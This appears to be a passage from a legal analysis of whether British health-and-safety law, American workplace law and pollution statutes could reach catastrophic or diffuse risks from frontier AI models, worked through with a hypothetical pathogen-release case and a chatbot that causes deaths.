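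HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, gives this step some official support because it extended the criterion in the same proportion. But HSE has withdrawn that document, and no court has adopted the method. The answer also depends on the rule used. If the permitted frequency fell with the square of the death toll, the limit would be 1 in 2 million, and the release's frequency would be 200 times the limit.

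The criterion also applies to one industrial activity at a time, such as the plant that one company controls at one location. The twenty companies in the first section have a combined chance of about 1 in 500 a year, which would be ten times the Canvey limit even without any extension, yet each could say that it was within the limit.

### A hundred deaths at one in a million

Employers must take reasonably practicable precautions even against broadly acceptable risks, so the chatbot's position on the lower line does not mean that HSE would ignore it. HSE also recognises that a low average risk can produce an unacceptable total across a large population.

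Gas is a useful comparison. In the late 1990s, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain a year, or nearly 40 people. The average risk was below HSE's lower line, but some landlords were avoiding simple safety checks and endangering their tenants, many of them young. HSE responded with enforcement where appropriate and publicity about annual checks. The chatbot has a higher average risk and more expected deaths, although the risk is spread over more people. If it also put some groups in much greater danger than others, it would closely resemble the gas case.

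HSE's method would look for such groups. Its assessors do not rely on an average person. They imagine several *hypothetical persons*, each with a fixed relation to the hazard, including people who are particularly vulnerable to it. If the chatbot's deaths all fell on 100,000 vulnerable users, the 1 in 1,000 risk to each would be ten times HSE's upper limit for the public, though the company could still truthfully report an average of one in a million. (It could also argue that the limit is for risks imposed on people, and that its users chose the product. That argument is weaker for a child or for somebody in a mental health crisis.)

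### Putting a price on the precautions

HSE uses a *value of preventing a fatality* to compare a safeguard's cost with the deaths it prevents. This value reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular life. At £1 million, cutting an average person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth £10. HSE used about £1 million in 2001, and doubled it for deaths from cancer because it thought people would pay more to avoid them. HSE's withdrawn chemical guidance gave £1.65 million for 2008. The table's £2.5 million is an assumption that roughly allows for inflation since then, not the current official value.

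The *disproportion factor* is the number of pounds an employer must be willing to spend for each pound of benefit before the cost becomes grossly disproportionate. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view that pipeline operators circulated, says only that the factor is at least 1 and depends on the circumstances. The withdrawn chemical guidance mentions a suggested maximum of 10. HSE has no formula for choosing the factor but believes it should rise with the risk.

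The most a company would have to spend each year is therefore:

deaths prevented a year × value of preventing a fatality × disproportion factor.

| Example and value used | Factor of 1 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Release, £1.65 million | £165,000 | £1.65 million |
| Release, £2.5 million | £250,000 | £2.5 million |
| Chatbot, £1.65 million | £165 million | £1.65 billion |
| Chatbot, £2.5 million | £250 million | £2.5 billion |

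These sums are for a safeguard that removes the whole risk, and would halve for one that removes half of it. They also count victims worldwide. If only the chatbot's 5 million British users counted, the figures in the last row would fall to £12.5 million and £125 million.

Even the highest of the release figures would pay for only a modest team of specialists. Suppose the model would earn £1 billion a year and another month of testing would remove the risk. The delay would cost about £83 million in revenue, less whatever the company saved by not running the model. Removing the risk for five years would be worth only £12.5 million at a factor of 10. On these figures, the company could lawfully refuse to wait, even though the outbreak might kill a thousand people.

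The chatbot's developer would still have to spend up to £2.50 per user each year at a factor of 1, and up to £25 at a factor of 10. Many safeguards for suicidal users or for questions about drug doses would probably cost less than that.

HSE considers more than the monetary value of expected deaths. It told its inspectors that judgments of gross disproportion should always reflect *societal risk*, the chance of killing many people at once, because society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. It admitted that the courts had given no guidance on this. In its chemical guidance, however, HSE said that it did not at the time enforce reductions in purely societal risks, and it noted research that questioned giving large accidents extra weight in the calculations.

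For the release example, this disagreement matters more than the value placed on a life. The release is well within the broadly acceptable region if judged by the risk to each person, but intolerable if judged by the extended disaster criterion. In the broadly acceptable region, the chemical guidance assumed a factor of zero for an employer that already followed good practice. For an intolerable risk to individuals, it required action almost irrespective of cost, and the same approach to societal risk would require the company to wait the extra month. HSE's documents do not resolve the conflict, so a court would have to choose between the two criteria.

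### When nobody knows the probability

All of this assumes that someone can estimate the risk. HSE observes that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences, such as the release in the example.

HSE's policy is to apply the precautionary principle when the evidence is too uncertain for an ordinary risk assessment but there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote. Good reason can come from experience of something similar, or from a sound theory of how the harm would happen, with peer review where necessary. For biological misuse, a developer's own tests might supply such a theory by showing that a model helps novices through steps they could not otherwise complete. A claim that some future model might escape human control is harder to assess, because there is less agreement about how this would happen.

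HSE then works from credible scenarios, which range from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one. When the likelihood is very uncertain, it may assume that the event will happen and focus on the consequences. For instance, it can assume that a suspected carcinogen causes cancer and impose strict controls. HSE also refuses to treat a lack of evidence of danger as proof of safety, although it accepts that a thorough search that repeatedly finds no danger is some evidence of safety.

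This policy works better for deciding whether to control a hazard than for deciding how much to spend. If an assessor assumed that the outbreak was certain, preventing a thousand deaths would be worth £2.5 billion before any disproportion factor, and almost no safeguard would be too expensive. An equally uncertain scenario with a million deaths would justify spending a thousand times more. HSE wrote the policy for its own decisions as a regulator, which it says are generally broader than the assessments it expects of employers. A prosecutor must still prove a material risk.

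### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

One response is to decide in advance how much risk is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two ways to do this. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm, as HSE's figures do. A *capability threshold* describes something a model can do that makes it too dangerous without further safeguards. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds of some kind for intolerable risks. Koessler and colleagues found that frontier companies were defining their thresholds by capability, and did not appear to have clear limits on the harm they would accept.

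Risk thresholds are common in other industries. American aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers have long experience of how aircraft parts fail, but Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. They therefore recommend that a company or regulator choose a tolerable risk, trace how a particular capability could lead to harm, and estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. The company would then rely mainly on this capability threshold to decide whether to proceed.

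A published capability threshold would give a court something more definite to examine than a disputed probability. If a model crossed the company's threshold and the company released the model without the safeguards it had promised, it would struggle to prove that those safeguards were not reasonably practicable. A company could avoid this problem by setting its thresholds very high, which is one reason for someone else to set them. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do so. The Canvey Island limit had that kind of authority, but no minister has made a comparable decision about AI.

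The indirect method still starts from an estimated probability, and anyone who can make up that estimate can often choose the result. The two experts in the first section put the yearly chance of the outbreak at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 million. At £2.5 million per death and a factor of 10, a company would have to spend up to £250 million a year under the first estimate and up to £2,500 under the second. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. Campaigners can also produce artificially high ones. A yearly one in a billion chance of killing 8 billion people comes to eight expected deaths a year, which would justify spending £200 million a year, although nobody could tell a one in a billion chance from a one in a trillion chance.

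This objection is serious if the court treats the result of such a calculation as a fact about the world, but less so if it works backwards from the cost of a particular safeguard. Suppose the safeguard costs £1 million a year and would entirely prevent an outbreak that kills 1,000 people. At £2.5 million per death, it is worth its cost if the yearly probability of the outbreak is above 1 in 2,500. With a factor of 10, the developer must install it if the probability is above 1 in 25,000. The court then needs to know only whether the probability is above that threshold.

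Sometimes the evidence will not settle even that, and the result will depend on who bears the burden of proof. A British developer would have to persuade the court that the probability was more likely than not below 1 in 25,000, so its defence would fail if nobody knew the probability. In Australia, the prosecution would probably fail in the same circumstances.

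## Why American workplace law stops at employees

American workplace law has no equivalent of the British duty to protect the public from a business's risks. The general duty clause requires an employer to protect "each of his employees" from recognised hazards at work, and it covers a hazard only if death or serious physical injury "to his employees" is likely or already happening. Both phrases limit the clause to employees, so a developer whose model endangered the public but not its own staff would not breach it.

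Some people who work for the developer also fall outside the clause. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces the clause, said in the Federal Register's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) that independent contractors are outside its jurisdiction. AI companies often use outside workers to label data and test models. If a staffing agency employs them, it owes them the duty, and the developer generally does not.

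OSHA's detailed rules, which it calls standards, can make a company responsible for the safety of another company's employees. In *Acosta v Hensel Phelps* (2018), a federal appeals court let OSHA cite the main contractor on a building site in Austin, Texas, where a subcontractor's employees had worked below an unprotected wall of earth. But the danger in that case was still to employees.

An employer can contest a citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal, and then in a federal appeals court. The penalties are small for a frontier developer. In 2025 the maximum was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. Under the Act, a wilful violation that kills an employee can be a crime, but only if the employer broke a standard, rule or order, so a breach of the general duty clause alone is never criminal. Employees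 cannot sue under the clause, but section 11(c) forbids retaliation against those who complain about safety.

### What OSHA has to prove

OSHA uses the general duty clause for hazards that no standard covers. The federal heat standard is still unfinished, for example, and National Law Review's *OSHA Revives National Emphasis Program for Heat-Related Illness* (2026) notes that OSHA can cite employers under the clause in the meantime. OSHA has no standard for frontier AI either, so an inspector would have to use the same clause.

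The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law*, by Lauren McFerran, a former chairman of the National Labor Relations Board, lists four things OSHA must prove: that the employer left its employees exposed to a hazard at work, that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard, that the hazard was causing or likely to cause death or serious injury, and that the employer had a practical way to reduce it.

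A hazard is recognised if the employer or its industry knew about it. In *American Smelting & Refining Co v OSHRC* (1974), OSHA found too much lead in the air at a company's plant. The company argued that the general duty clause covered only hazards that people could detect with their senses. The appeals court disagreed, and the company had in any case been measuring the lead. The ruling helps OSHA with AI, because nobody can detect a model's dangerous capabilities without testing.

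The leading case on feasibility is *National Realty v OSHRC* (1973). A front-end loader stalled, swerved off an earth ramp and toppled onto a foreman who had been riding on its running board, killing him. The court accepted that riding on the equipment was a recognised hazard, but set aside the citation because OSHA had not shown what the company should have done to prevent it. An American inspector must therefore name the missing precaution and show that it would have worked, whereas section 40 makes a British employer prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

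The court also said that an expensive precaution can still be feasible, but that OSHA should set a standard if the cost would clearly threaten the employer's economic viability. The British test instead compares cost with risk, and HSE ignores whether the employer can afford the safeguard. Few single safeguards would threaten the viability of a large AI company.

The harm must also be physical. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi read "illnesses" in the Act's record-keeping section as physical conditions only. The case concerned an Exxon refinery employee who was diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder after an incident. The general duty clause includes the word "physical", so it would probably not protect a worker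 traumatised by violent material an AI company made her review, unless the trauma led to physical injury or death.

### What has to be "likely"

If the clause required the accident itself to be likely, the release example would not qualify, and OSHA could do very little before accidents happened.

Courts have not required an accident to be probable for a hazard to count as "likely" to cause serious harm. In *National Realty*, the court assumed that any given ride on a loader had less than a 50% chance of ending badly, but rejected a mathematical test. It was enough that the practice could cause serious harm without "a freakish or utterly implausible concurrence of circumstances". The Review Commission was more explicit in *Waldon Healthcare Center* (1993), a case about nursing home staff who might catch hepatitis B from patients' blood. It held that "likely" concerns the severity of the result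 if an accident occurs, and does not require the accident itself to be likely.

In *California Stevedore & Ballast v OSHRC* (1975), the court gave a similar reading to "substantial probability", a phrase the Act uses to define a serious violation. It did not think Congress wanted employers to guess at the odds of an accident before deciding whether to obey a safety rule.

The accident must be possible without freakish circumstances, which is a low bar, and death or serious injury must be likely once it has happened. Whether a 1 in 10,000 chance per year counts as freakish is debatable. Such an event is rare, but the safety industry spends much of its time on rarer ones, and an outbreak that follows from deliberate misuse does not need an implausible series of coincidences.

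A case can also succeed when the harm involves deliberate misuse. In *Integra Health Management* (2019), a client with a history of violence stabbed a social service worker to death when she visited his home in Florida. The employer argued that the Act does not cover the hazard of a third party's crime. The Review Commission disagreed because the danger came from the nature of the work she had been sent to do.

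OSHA must also identify an actual hazard, not just the possibility of one. In *Pelron Corp* (1986), it cited a chemical company over the possibility that ethylene oxide, a flammable gas, would accumulate at its plant. The Review Commission rejected this because a hazardous condition that might arise is only a *potential* hazard. Many industries are dangerous by nature, and if OSHA could treat their normal activities as the hazard, it would no longer have to prove that a hazard existed. A citation that alleged only "the possible misuse of an advanced model" would have the same defect. It would need to identify something closer to a workplace condition, such as staff handling a particular pathogen without particular equipment.

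A death does not prove that there was a hazard. *A.H. Sturgill Roofing* (2019) concerned a 60-year-old temporary worker who collapsed on a roof in Ohio on his first day and later died. The Review Commission threw out the citation because OSHA had not shown that it was hot enough that morning to be hazardous.

### Benzene, and a glass of water

The Supreme Court came closest to putting numbers on acceptable risk in *Industrial Union Department v American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the *Benzene* case. OSHA had cut the limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe, so employers should reduce the level as far as is feasible. It had not estimated how many lives the change would save.

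The Court struck the standard down by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality of four, held that OSHA must first find that a workplace presents a significant risk of harm. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water could not be significant. But if the odds were one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it.

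Those figures differ by a factor of a million, and most interesting risks fall between them. Stevens also denied that the test was a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA could make cautious assumptions and rely on reputable scientific opinion short of certainty, but it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that this left workers exposed when scientists had good reason to suspect a danger but could not yet measure it. His objection would apply to much of the evidence on AI.

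The example of the water also shows how badly this approach handles diffuse harm. The United States had about 225 million people in 1980. If each drank five glasses of water a day, and each glass carried a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer, the water would kill:

225,000,000 × 5 × 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 1.1 people a day, or about 410 a year.

That is four times the number of deaths in the chatbot example, from a risk that the plurality thought obviously insignificant. Stevens was presumably thinking of one person drinking one glass. But then whether a risk counts as significant depends on the unit chosen, and a chatbot company could make its risk look negligible by stating it per conversation.

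*Benzene* interprets OSHA's power to set standards, and significant risk is not one of the four elements of the general duty clause. But the Review Commission borrowed the idea in *Kastalon* (1986), a general duty case about a suspected carcinogen. If OSHA tried to write a standard for AI developers, *Benzene* would apply directly, and OSHA would have to find a significant risk to the developers' employees.

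### The killer whale case and developers' own warnings

In February 2010 a killer whale called Tilikum dragged a trainer, Dawn Brancheau, into a pool at SeaWorld in Orlando and killed her. He had been involved in earlier deaths. OSHA cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause for letting trainers work close to killer whales during performances. The final penalty for that violation was $7,000.

In *SeaWorld of Florida v Perez* (2014), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the citation by two votes to one. SeaWorld argued that its training and safety protocols had controlled the danger and that its trainers had accepted the remaining risk. The majority found that those protocols, along with the company's incident reports, showed that SeaWorld itself regarded the whales as dangerous and unpredictable. The court also held that a worker's acceptance of risk does not excuse the employer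 under the Act, noting that logging, roofing and firefighting are dangerous too. Keeping trainers behind barriers or at a minimum distance was feasible, since SeaWorld already did this with Tilikum after the death.

Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge of that court, dissented. He thought Congress had never meant a vaguely worded clause to give OSHA control over sports and entertainment, and that the majority's reasoning would let OSHA ban punt returns in American football. He thought society could let adults decide whether such risks were worth taking.

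The majority's treatment of recognition matters for AI because frontier developers publish so much about the dangers of their own products, including their capability thresholds and descriptions of their tests for biological and cyber capabilities. After *SeaWorld*, a developer would find it hard to claim it had not recognised a danger described in its own safety documents. A company that disclosed less would not necessarily have a stronger defence, because the knowledge of safety experts in the industry also counts.

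But a warning is evidence only of the hazard it describes. If a company warns that terrorists might use its model to make a pathogen, it has recognised a danger to the public. That does not show that its own programmers face a recognised hazard at work. The wording may also matter, because a company that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability has recognised a possibility, which after *Pelron* may not be enough to establish a recognised hazard.

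There is also a policy reason for caution, since a company's lawyers would advise it to publish fewer warnings if every one counted against it. The Review Commission has partly addressed this by treating an employer's precautions, in combination with other evidence, as evidence that it recognized a hazard. The warnings are therefore likely to help OSHA most in cases it could already bring, where the developer's employees face the danger because of their work.

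### Workplace hazards and the hazards of daily life

The Supreme Court further limited OSHA's reach in *NFIB v OSHA* (2022), when it blocked an emergency standard that the agency had issued during the Covid-19 pandemic. The standard required employers with at least 100 workers to ensure that those workers were either vaccinated or tested weekly and masked. It covered about 84 million people. The Court blocked it by six votes to three because it found that the challengers were likely to succeed, and OSHA withdrew it soon afterwards.

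The majority reasoned that Covid was a risk in many workplaces but an *occupational* hazard in few. Like crime or air pollution, it was also a risk elsewhere, and people could catch it at home, at school or at a sports event. If OSHA could regulate the hazards of daily life merely because most Americans have jobs, they said, its power would be almost unlimited. The three dissenters replied that fire and faulty wiring also exist outside the workplace, yet nobody doubts that OSHA can regulate them.

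The majority left OSHA free to act where a job or workplace created a special danger, giving the example of researchers who work with the Covid virus. Some AI work fits that exception closely. If a developer employed biologists to test in a laboratory whether a model's instructions for handling a pathogen worked, their exposure would come from their jobs, and the clause would protect them.

An outbreak in the general population looks much more like Covid, because a developer's employees would catch the disease in the same places as everyone else. OSHA could try to distinguish *NFIB* by pointing out that ordinary employers did not create Covid, whereas the developer had helped create this outbreak. That difference is real but may not be relevant. An engineer who left the company to become a teacher would face the same risk, so it would be odd to call it a hazard of her employment. *NFIB* concerned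 an emergency standard rather than the general duty clause, but its reasoning about the Act's purpose seems to apply to both.

### The 2025 proposal

In July 2025 OSHA proposed in the Federal Register to adopt Kavanaugh's view. Under the proposal, the clause would not require employers to remove a hazard from an inherently risky activity if the activity was integral to a "professional or performance-based occupation", the hazard could not be eliminated without fundamentally altering or prohibiting the activity, and the employer had made reasonable efforts to control the hazard. The non-exhaustive list of sectors includes live entertainment, animal handling, motorsports and combat simulation training. OSHA expected the change to affect only about 1,500 employees.

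People disagree about how far the proposal would reach. McFerran points out that OSHA asked the public to suggest further occupations, and that industry representatives were already urging their clients to do so. JD Supra's *OSHA's Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications* argues that critics have misunderstood the proposal, and that employers would still be expected to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank concerned with low- and middle-income workers, asked OSHA to withdraw it. Officials from Pennsylvania and 16 other states also filed comments, according to Mitchell Williams' *Interpretation of the General Duty Clause/Limitation for Inherently Risky Professional Activities* (2025).

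OSHA does not appear to have issued a final rule. National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, July 10, 2026* (2026) reported that the government's July 2026 regulatory agenda scheduled a public hearing for August. But OSHA's (2026) schedule for 19 to 26 August lists hearings on respirators, ladders and safety colours, and none on the general duty clause.

If OSHA adopts the rule, an AI company might describe dangerous-capability testing as an inherently risky professional activity. The argument would be weak wherever protective equipment could make the tests safe without changing them. OSHA's reasoning is a bigger obstacle to using the clause for AI. The agency relies on the *major questions doctrine*, which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency can decide matters of great economic or political significance, and it cites *NFIB* as an example. Since OSHA doubts that it may regulate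 whale shows without clearer authorization from Congress, it is unlikely to claim power over the release of frontier models.

Reinterpreting the word "employees" would not extend OSHA's authority much either. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to the agency, and the Exxon ruling shows how an appeals court may interpret OSHA's Act independently.

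### What is left of the two examples

Suppose that each developer has 5,000 American employees, who face the same risk as everybody else. In the release example, the individual risk is 1 in a billion a year, so the expected number of deaths among the staff is:

5,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.000005 a year, or one death in 200,000 years.

In the chatbot example, if all 5,000 staff use the product, expected deaths among them are 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. In both cases, the staff bear only 1/20,000 of the total risk. The clause doesn't cover the rest, and wouldn't even if the outbreak were certain to happen tomorrow.

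OSHA would struggle even with the part that remains. If the outbreak reached 100 million people and killed 1,000 of them, the expected number of deaths among the staff would be 0.05, so probably no employee would die even after the outbreak had begun. OSHA could avoid this problem by treating infection as the accident and asking how often the disease kills those who catch it, but *NFIB* would still be an obstacle.

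Workplace law covers slightly more of the chatbot's risk when other companies' employees use it at work. A business that required 10,000 staff to use the chatbot would owe them a duty of its own. If each faced a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, the business could expect one death a century, and an inspector would be very unlikely to notice the risk.

### State laws that protect more people

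Some states go further than the federal Act. Wisconsin's safe place statute requires employers to make a place of employment safe for employees and for "frequenters", meaning anyone else on the premises who is not trespassing. Section 200 of New York's Labor Law similarly protects those "lawfully frequenting" a workplace. These statutes depend on physical presence, so they might protect a journalist who caught an infection while touring a developer's laboratory, but not someone using a chatbot at home.

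California comes closer to covering AI products. Under Section 387 of its Penal Code, a company or manager with actual knowledge of a "serious concealed danger" in a product or business practice must report it in writing to the state's occupational safety division and warn affected employees, normally within 15 days. The danger need not be to employees, and the definition of a product includes intangible goods and services, so it could plausibly include an AI model.

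But the law's limits would probably exclude both examples. The product must create a *substantial* probability of death, great bodily harm or serious exposure to an individual, and one in a million is not substantial on any natural reading. If the chatbot's risk fell entirely on 100,000 vulnerable users, at 1 in 1,000 each, a prosecutor would have a better argument, though still not an easy one. The danger must also fall within the regulatory authority of an agency listed in the statute, such as the occupational safety division or the federal Food and Drug Administration. It is unclear whether the dangers of a general-purpose model fall within any listed agency's authority.

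## Pollution law: generous about uncertainty, strict about substances

Pollution statutes protect the general public, so they avoid the limit that keeps the general duty clause from covering most AI risks. But they apply only to physical things such as chemicals, smoke and rubbish.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

The Eighth Circuit's *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) concerned an iron ore plant at Silver Bay, Minnesota, that flushed about 67,000 tons of crushed rock into Lake Superior every day. Some of the rock contained fibres that experts could not meaningfully distinguish from a type of asbestos that causes cancer in workers who inhale it. Duluth and other communities got their drinking water from the lake. Nobody knew how many fibres people were taking in or whether swallowing them was dangerous. The trial judge heard more than 100 witnesses over 139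 days and ordered the plant to close at once.

The evidence of harm was weak. A study of tissue from recently deceased Duluth residents found virtually no fibres from the plant. The main court-appointed expert, Dr Arnold Brown, could not predict any cancers, although as a physician he thought the fibres should not be in people's drinking water. The appeals court accepted that harm was not more likely than not. It still held that the discharge was "endangering the health or welfare of persons" under the federal water pollution statute, because an acceptable but unproved medical theory gave reasonable cause for concern. Because the evidence was weak, however, the court gave Reserve Mining a reasonable time to move its waste onto land, which the company began to do in 1980, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company*.

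A year later, the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) upheld rules to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The manufacturers argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. The court rejected both arguments, five to four. It held that danger combines probability with severity, so the more severe a harm is, the less probable it has to be to endanger the public. EPA could rely on incomplete data and theoretical projections, but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

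A panel of three judges had earlier struck down the same rules, reasoning that the only convincing proof of a future harm is a past one. That reasoning would rule out regulation to prevent any unprecedented catastrophe. The full court answered that nobody had put so much lead into the air before, so there was no past disaster to learn from, and that Congress wanted regulation to come before the harm. A regulator worried about frontier AI would want to make the same argument.

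The manufacturers also argued, unsuccessfully, that EPA must consider the lead from petrol in isolation, although people also absorb lead from food, paint and dust. The court imagined someone whose blood contained 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams from the air, which alone would be no danger, and another 30 from food, for a total that would be a definite threat. If EPA had to exempt every source that was harmless by itself, it could never regulate any of them. Twenty AI developers who each blamed the other nineteen for a shared harm would be making the same argument.

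By this reasoning, both the release and the chatbot could count as endangerment if the danger came from a chemical. The chatbot would be the easier case, because EPA had considered the health of whole urban populations and did not have to say which children the lead would harm. The release would depend on the trade-off between probability and severity, which has limits. In a footnote, the court mentioned a catastrophic reactor accident that it had earlier thought so improbable that the nuclear regulator needed to consider it only minimally. The court did not decide how remote a danger can be and still count, so it is unclear whether 1 in 10,000 a year would be enough.

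How much proof a regulator needs depends largely on whether the legal text uses the word "endanger". At that time, EPA could set a national air quality standard only for a pollutant that had an actual "adverse effect", and the D.C. Circuit read those words as requiring proof of harm. Reserve Mining's state permit similarly prohibited "material adverse effects" on the water. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976), the Eighth Circuit refused in a later appeal to treat reasonable medical concern as such an effect. The company still had to pay penalties because its waste had discoloured the lake. In 1977 Congress rewrote several parts of the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public, which gave the approach in *Ethyl* a firmer basis in statute.

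### Waste that "may present" a danger

Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, the main American waste statute, the federal government can sue over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment", and a parallel section lets private citizens sue. Courts have read this test generously, largely because Congress included the word "may", although in *Reserve Mining* the Eighth Circuit thought that "imminent and substantial endangerment", in a different statute, meant a greater risk than "endangering" alone.

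*Endangerment* has the same meaning as in *Ethyl*. *Imminent* describes the threat, not the injury. In *Meghrig v KFC Western* (1996), KFC had cleaned up oil-contaminated soil on its land in Los Angeles and then sued the previous owners for the cost. The Supreme Court held that the threat must exist now, even if people will not feel its effects until later. KFC lost because it had already removed the threat. *Maine People's Alliance v Mallinckrodt* (2006) concerned mercury that a chemical plant had discharged into the Penobscot River. The appeals court held that a reasonable prospect of future harm is enough if the threat is near-term and the potential harm is serious.

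*Substantial* means serious, but the plaintiff need not quantify the danger. In *Interfaith Community Organization v Honeywell* (2005), about chromium waste in Jersey City, another appeals court refused to add a quantitative requirement that is not in the statute. Plaintiffs still lose under this test. In *Simsbury-Avon Preservation Society v Metacon Gun Club* (2009), campaigners showed that a shooting range had left lead in the soil, but they had too little evidence that it was likely to harm anyone.

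If this test applied to AI, the threat in the release example would plainly be serious and would exist from the day the company released the model, but a court might doubt that a 1 in 10,000 chance per year is a reasonable prospect. The chatbot example would meet the test more easily. However, a court would not reach these questions, because the statute covers only solid or hazardous waste, which means garbage and other discarded material.

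### A harm spread across the world

The Clean Air Act has even covered a harm spread over the whole planet. In *Massachusetts v EPA* (2007), states and other parties challenged EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The Act defines "air pollutant" to include any physical, chemical or biological substance or matter that enters the outdoor air. The Supreme Court found that Massachusetts had standing and held, by five votes to four, that carbon dioxide fits this definition. EPA therefore had to decide whether the gases endangered the public, unless the science was too uncertain for any reasoned judgment. It could not refuse to decide simply because it preferred other policies.

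Justice Scalia objected in dissent that everything airborne, "from Frisbees to flatulence," would now be an air pollutant, but even this mocking interpretation includes only things that are in the air.

In 2009, EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that new vehicles contribute to the danger, as Mondaq's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation* explains. American vehicles produced only about 4% of the world's emissions, and EPA could not have named anyone those emissions would kill. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012 without requiring EPA to set a numerical threshold for danger. This is probably the best American precedent for bringing diffuse harm within an old statute.

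The finding is no longer in force. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) reports that EPA finalised the repeal on 12 February 2026 and removed all federal greenhouse gas standards for motor vehicles with it. A coalition of health and environmental groups sued on 18 February, the day EPA published the repeal, and 22 states and several cities followed in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. EPA*. On 5 October the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young people challenge it (Lotshaw 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*), but it did not rule on whether the repeal is lawful.

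The dispute may well reach the Supreme Court. *From Massachusetts to Major Questions* points out that three of the four dissenters from the 2007 decision are still on the Court, while none of the five justices in the majority is. EPA has proposed to rescind similar findings about power plants, according to National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules*.

For diffuse harm, EPA's legal argument matters more than its view of climate science. In its 2025 proposal, EPA argued that the section on vehicles covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. If the courts accept this, a harm could be too widespread for that section to cover, even when its cause is clearly a substance. *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), an analysis by Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), examines the potential tension between EPA's reasoning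 and *Massachusetts v EPA*.

### Weights, outputs and pathogens

Courts can be strict about substances even when they are generous about risk, as *Reserve Mining* shows. A Minnesota rule required special filters for "the processing of asbestos". The Eighth Circuit accepted that the company's plant gave off fibres like asbestos and that these created a risk to the public, but it refused to apply the rule because the company processed iron ore, in which asbestos was at most a contaminant. Given such a narrow reading, it is hard to imagine a court treating a computer file as a pollutant.

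The file would contain a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to a user. Copying weights to a server puts nothing harmful into the air, water or soil. If a company threw away the hard disk they were stored on, the disk would be waste, but a waste inspector would be concerned only with its metals and plastics. A model's *outputs*, such as an answer on a screen, are no more physical than its weights.

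In *Ethyl*, the court tolerated great uncertainty about how lead travelled from exhaust pipes to street dust to children's blood, but lead was present at every step. In the release example, a file produces an answer that informs a criminal's decision, and a harmful substance appears only near the end. In the chatbot example, the harm may involve no substance at all. If a power station instead raised the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of 100 million people downwind, it would cause the same hundred deaths, but the Clean Air Act would cover its smoke.

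A pathogen that somebody makes with a model's help is a harder case, because it is physical. The table compares the main definitions.

| Law | What it covers | Weights and outputs | The pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Clean Air Act | Physical, chemical or biological matter that enters outdoor air | No | Probably, once somebody releases it outdoors |
| US waste statute | Discarded material | No | Only as laboratory waste |
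| Clean Air Act, section 112(r) | Extremely hazardous substances at a fixed site | No | Doubtful |
| British and EU major-accident rules | Listed dangerous substances above a set quantity | No | No |
| Pollution permits in England and Wales | Emissions from listed types of installation | No | Not in an attack |

The Clean Air Act's reference to biological matter gives EPA its best argument. The Act's emergency section lets EPA sue anyone "causing or contributing to" pollution when a source is presenting an imminent and substantial endangerment. EPA could say that a developer contributed if its model helped make a pathogen. But a pollution source must already be presenting the danger, so EPA could not use this section against a model that nobody has yet misused.

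The waste statute is less promising. In *No Spray Coalition v New York* (2001), campaigners argued that pesticides became waste when the city sprayed them into the air to kill mosquitoes. The appeals court disagreed, because using a material for its intended purpose is not discarding it. By that reasoning, a pathogen released by a terrorist would not be waste either. A laboratory's contaminated rubbish would count as waste, but the plaintiff would have to show that the AI developer had contributed to its handling or disposal.

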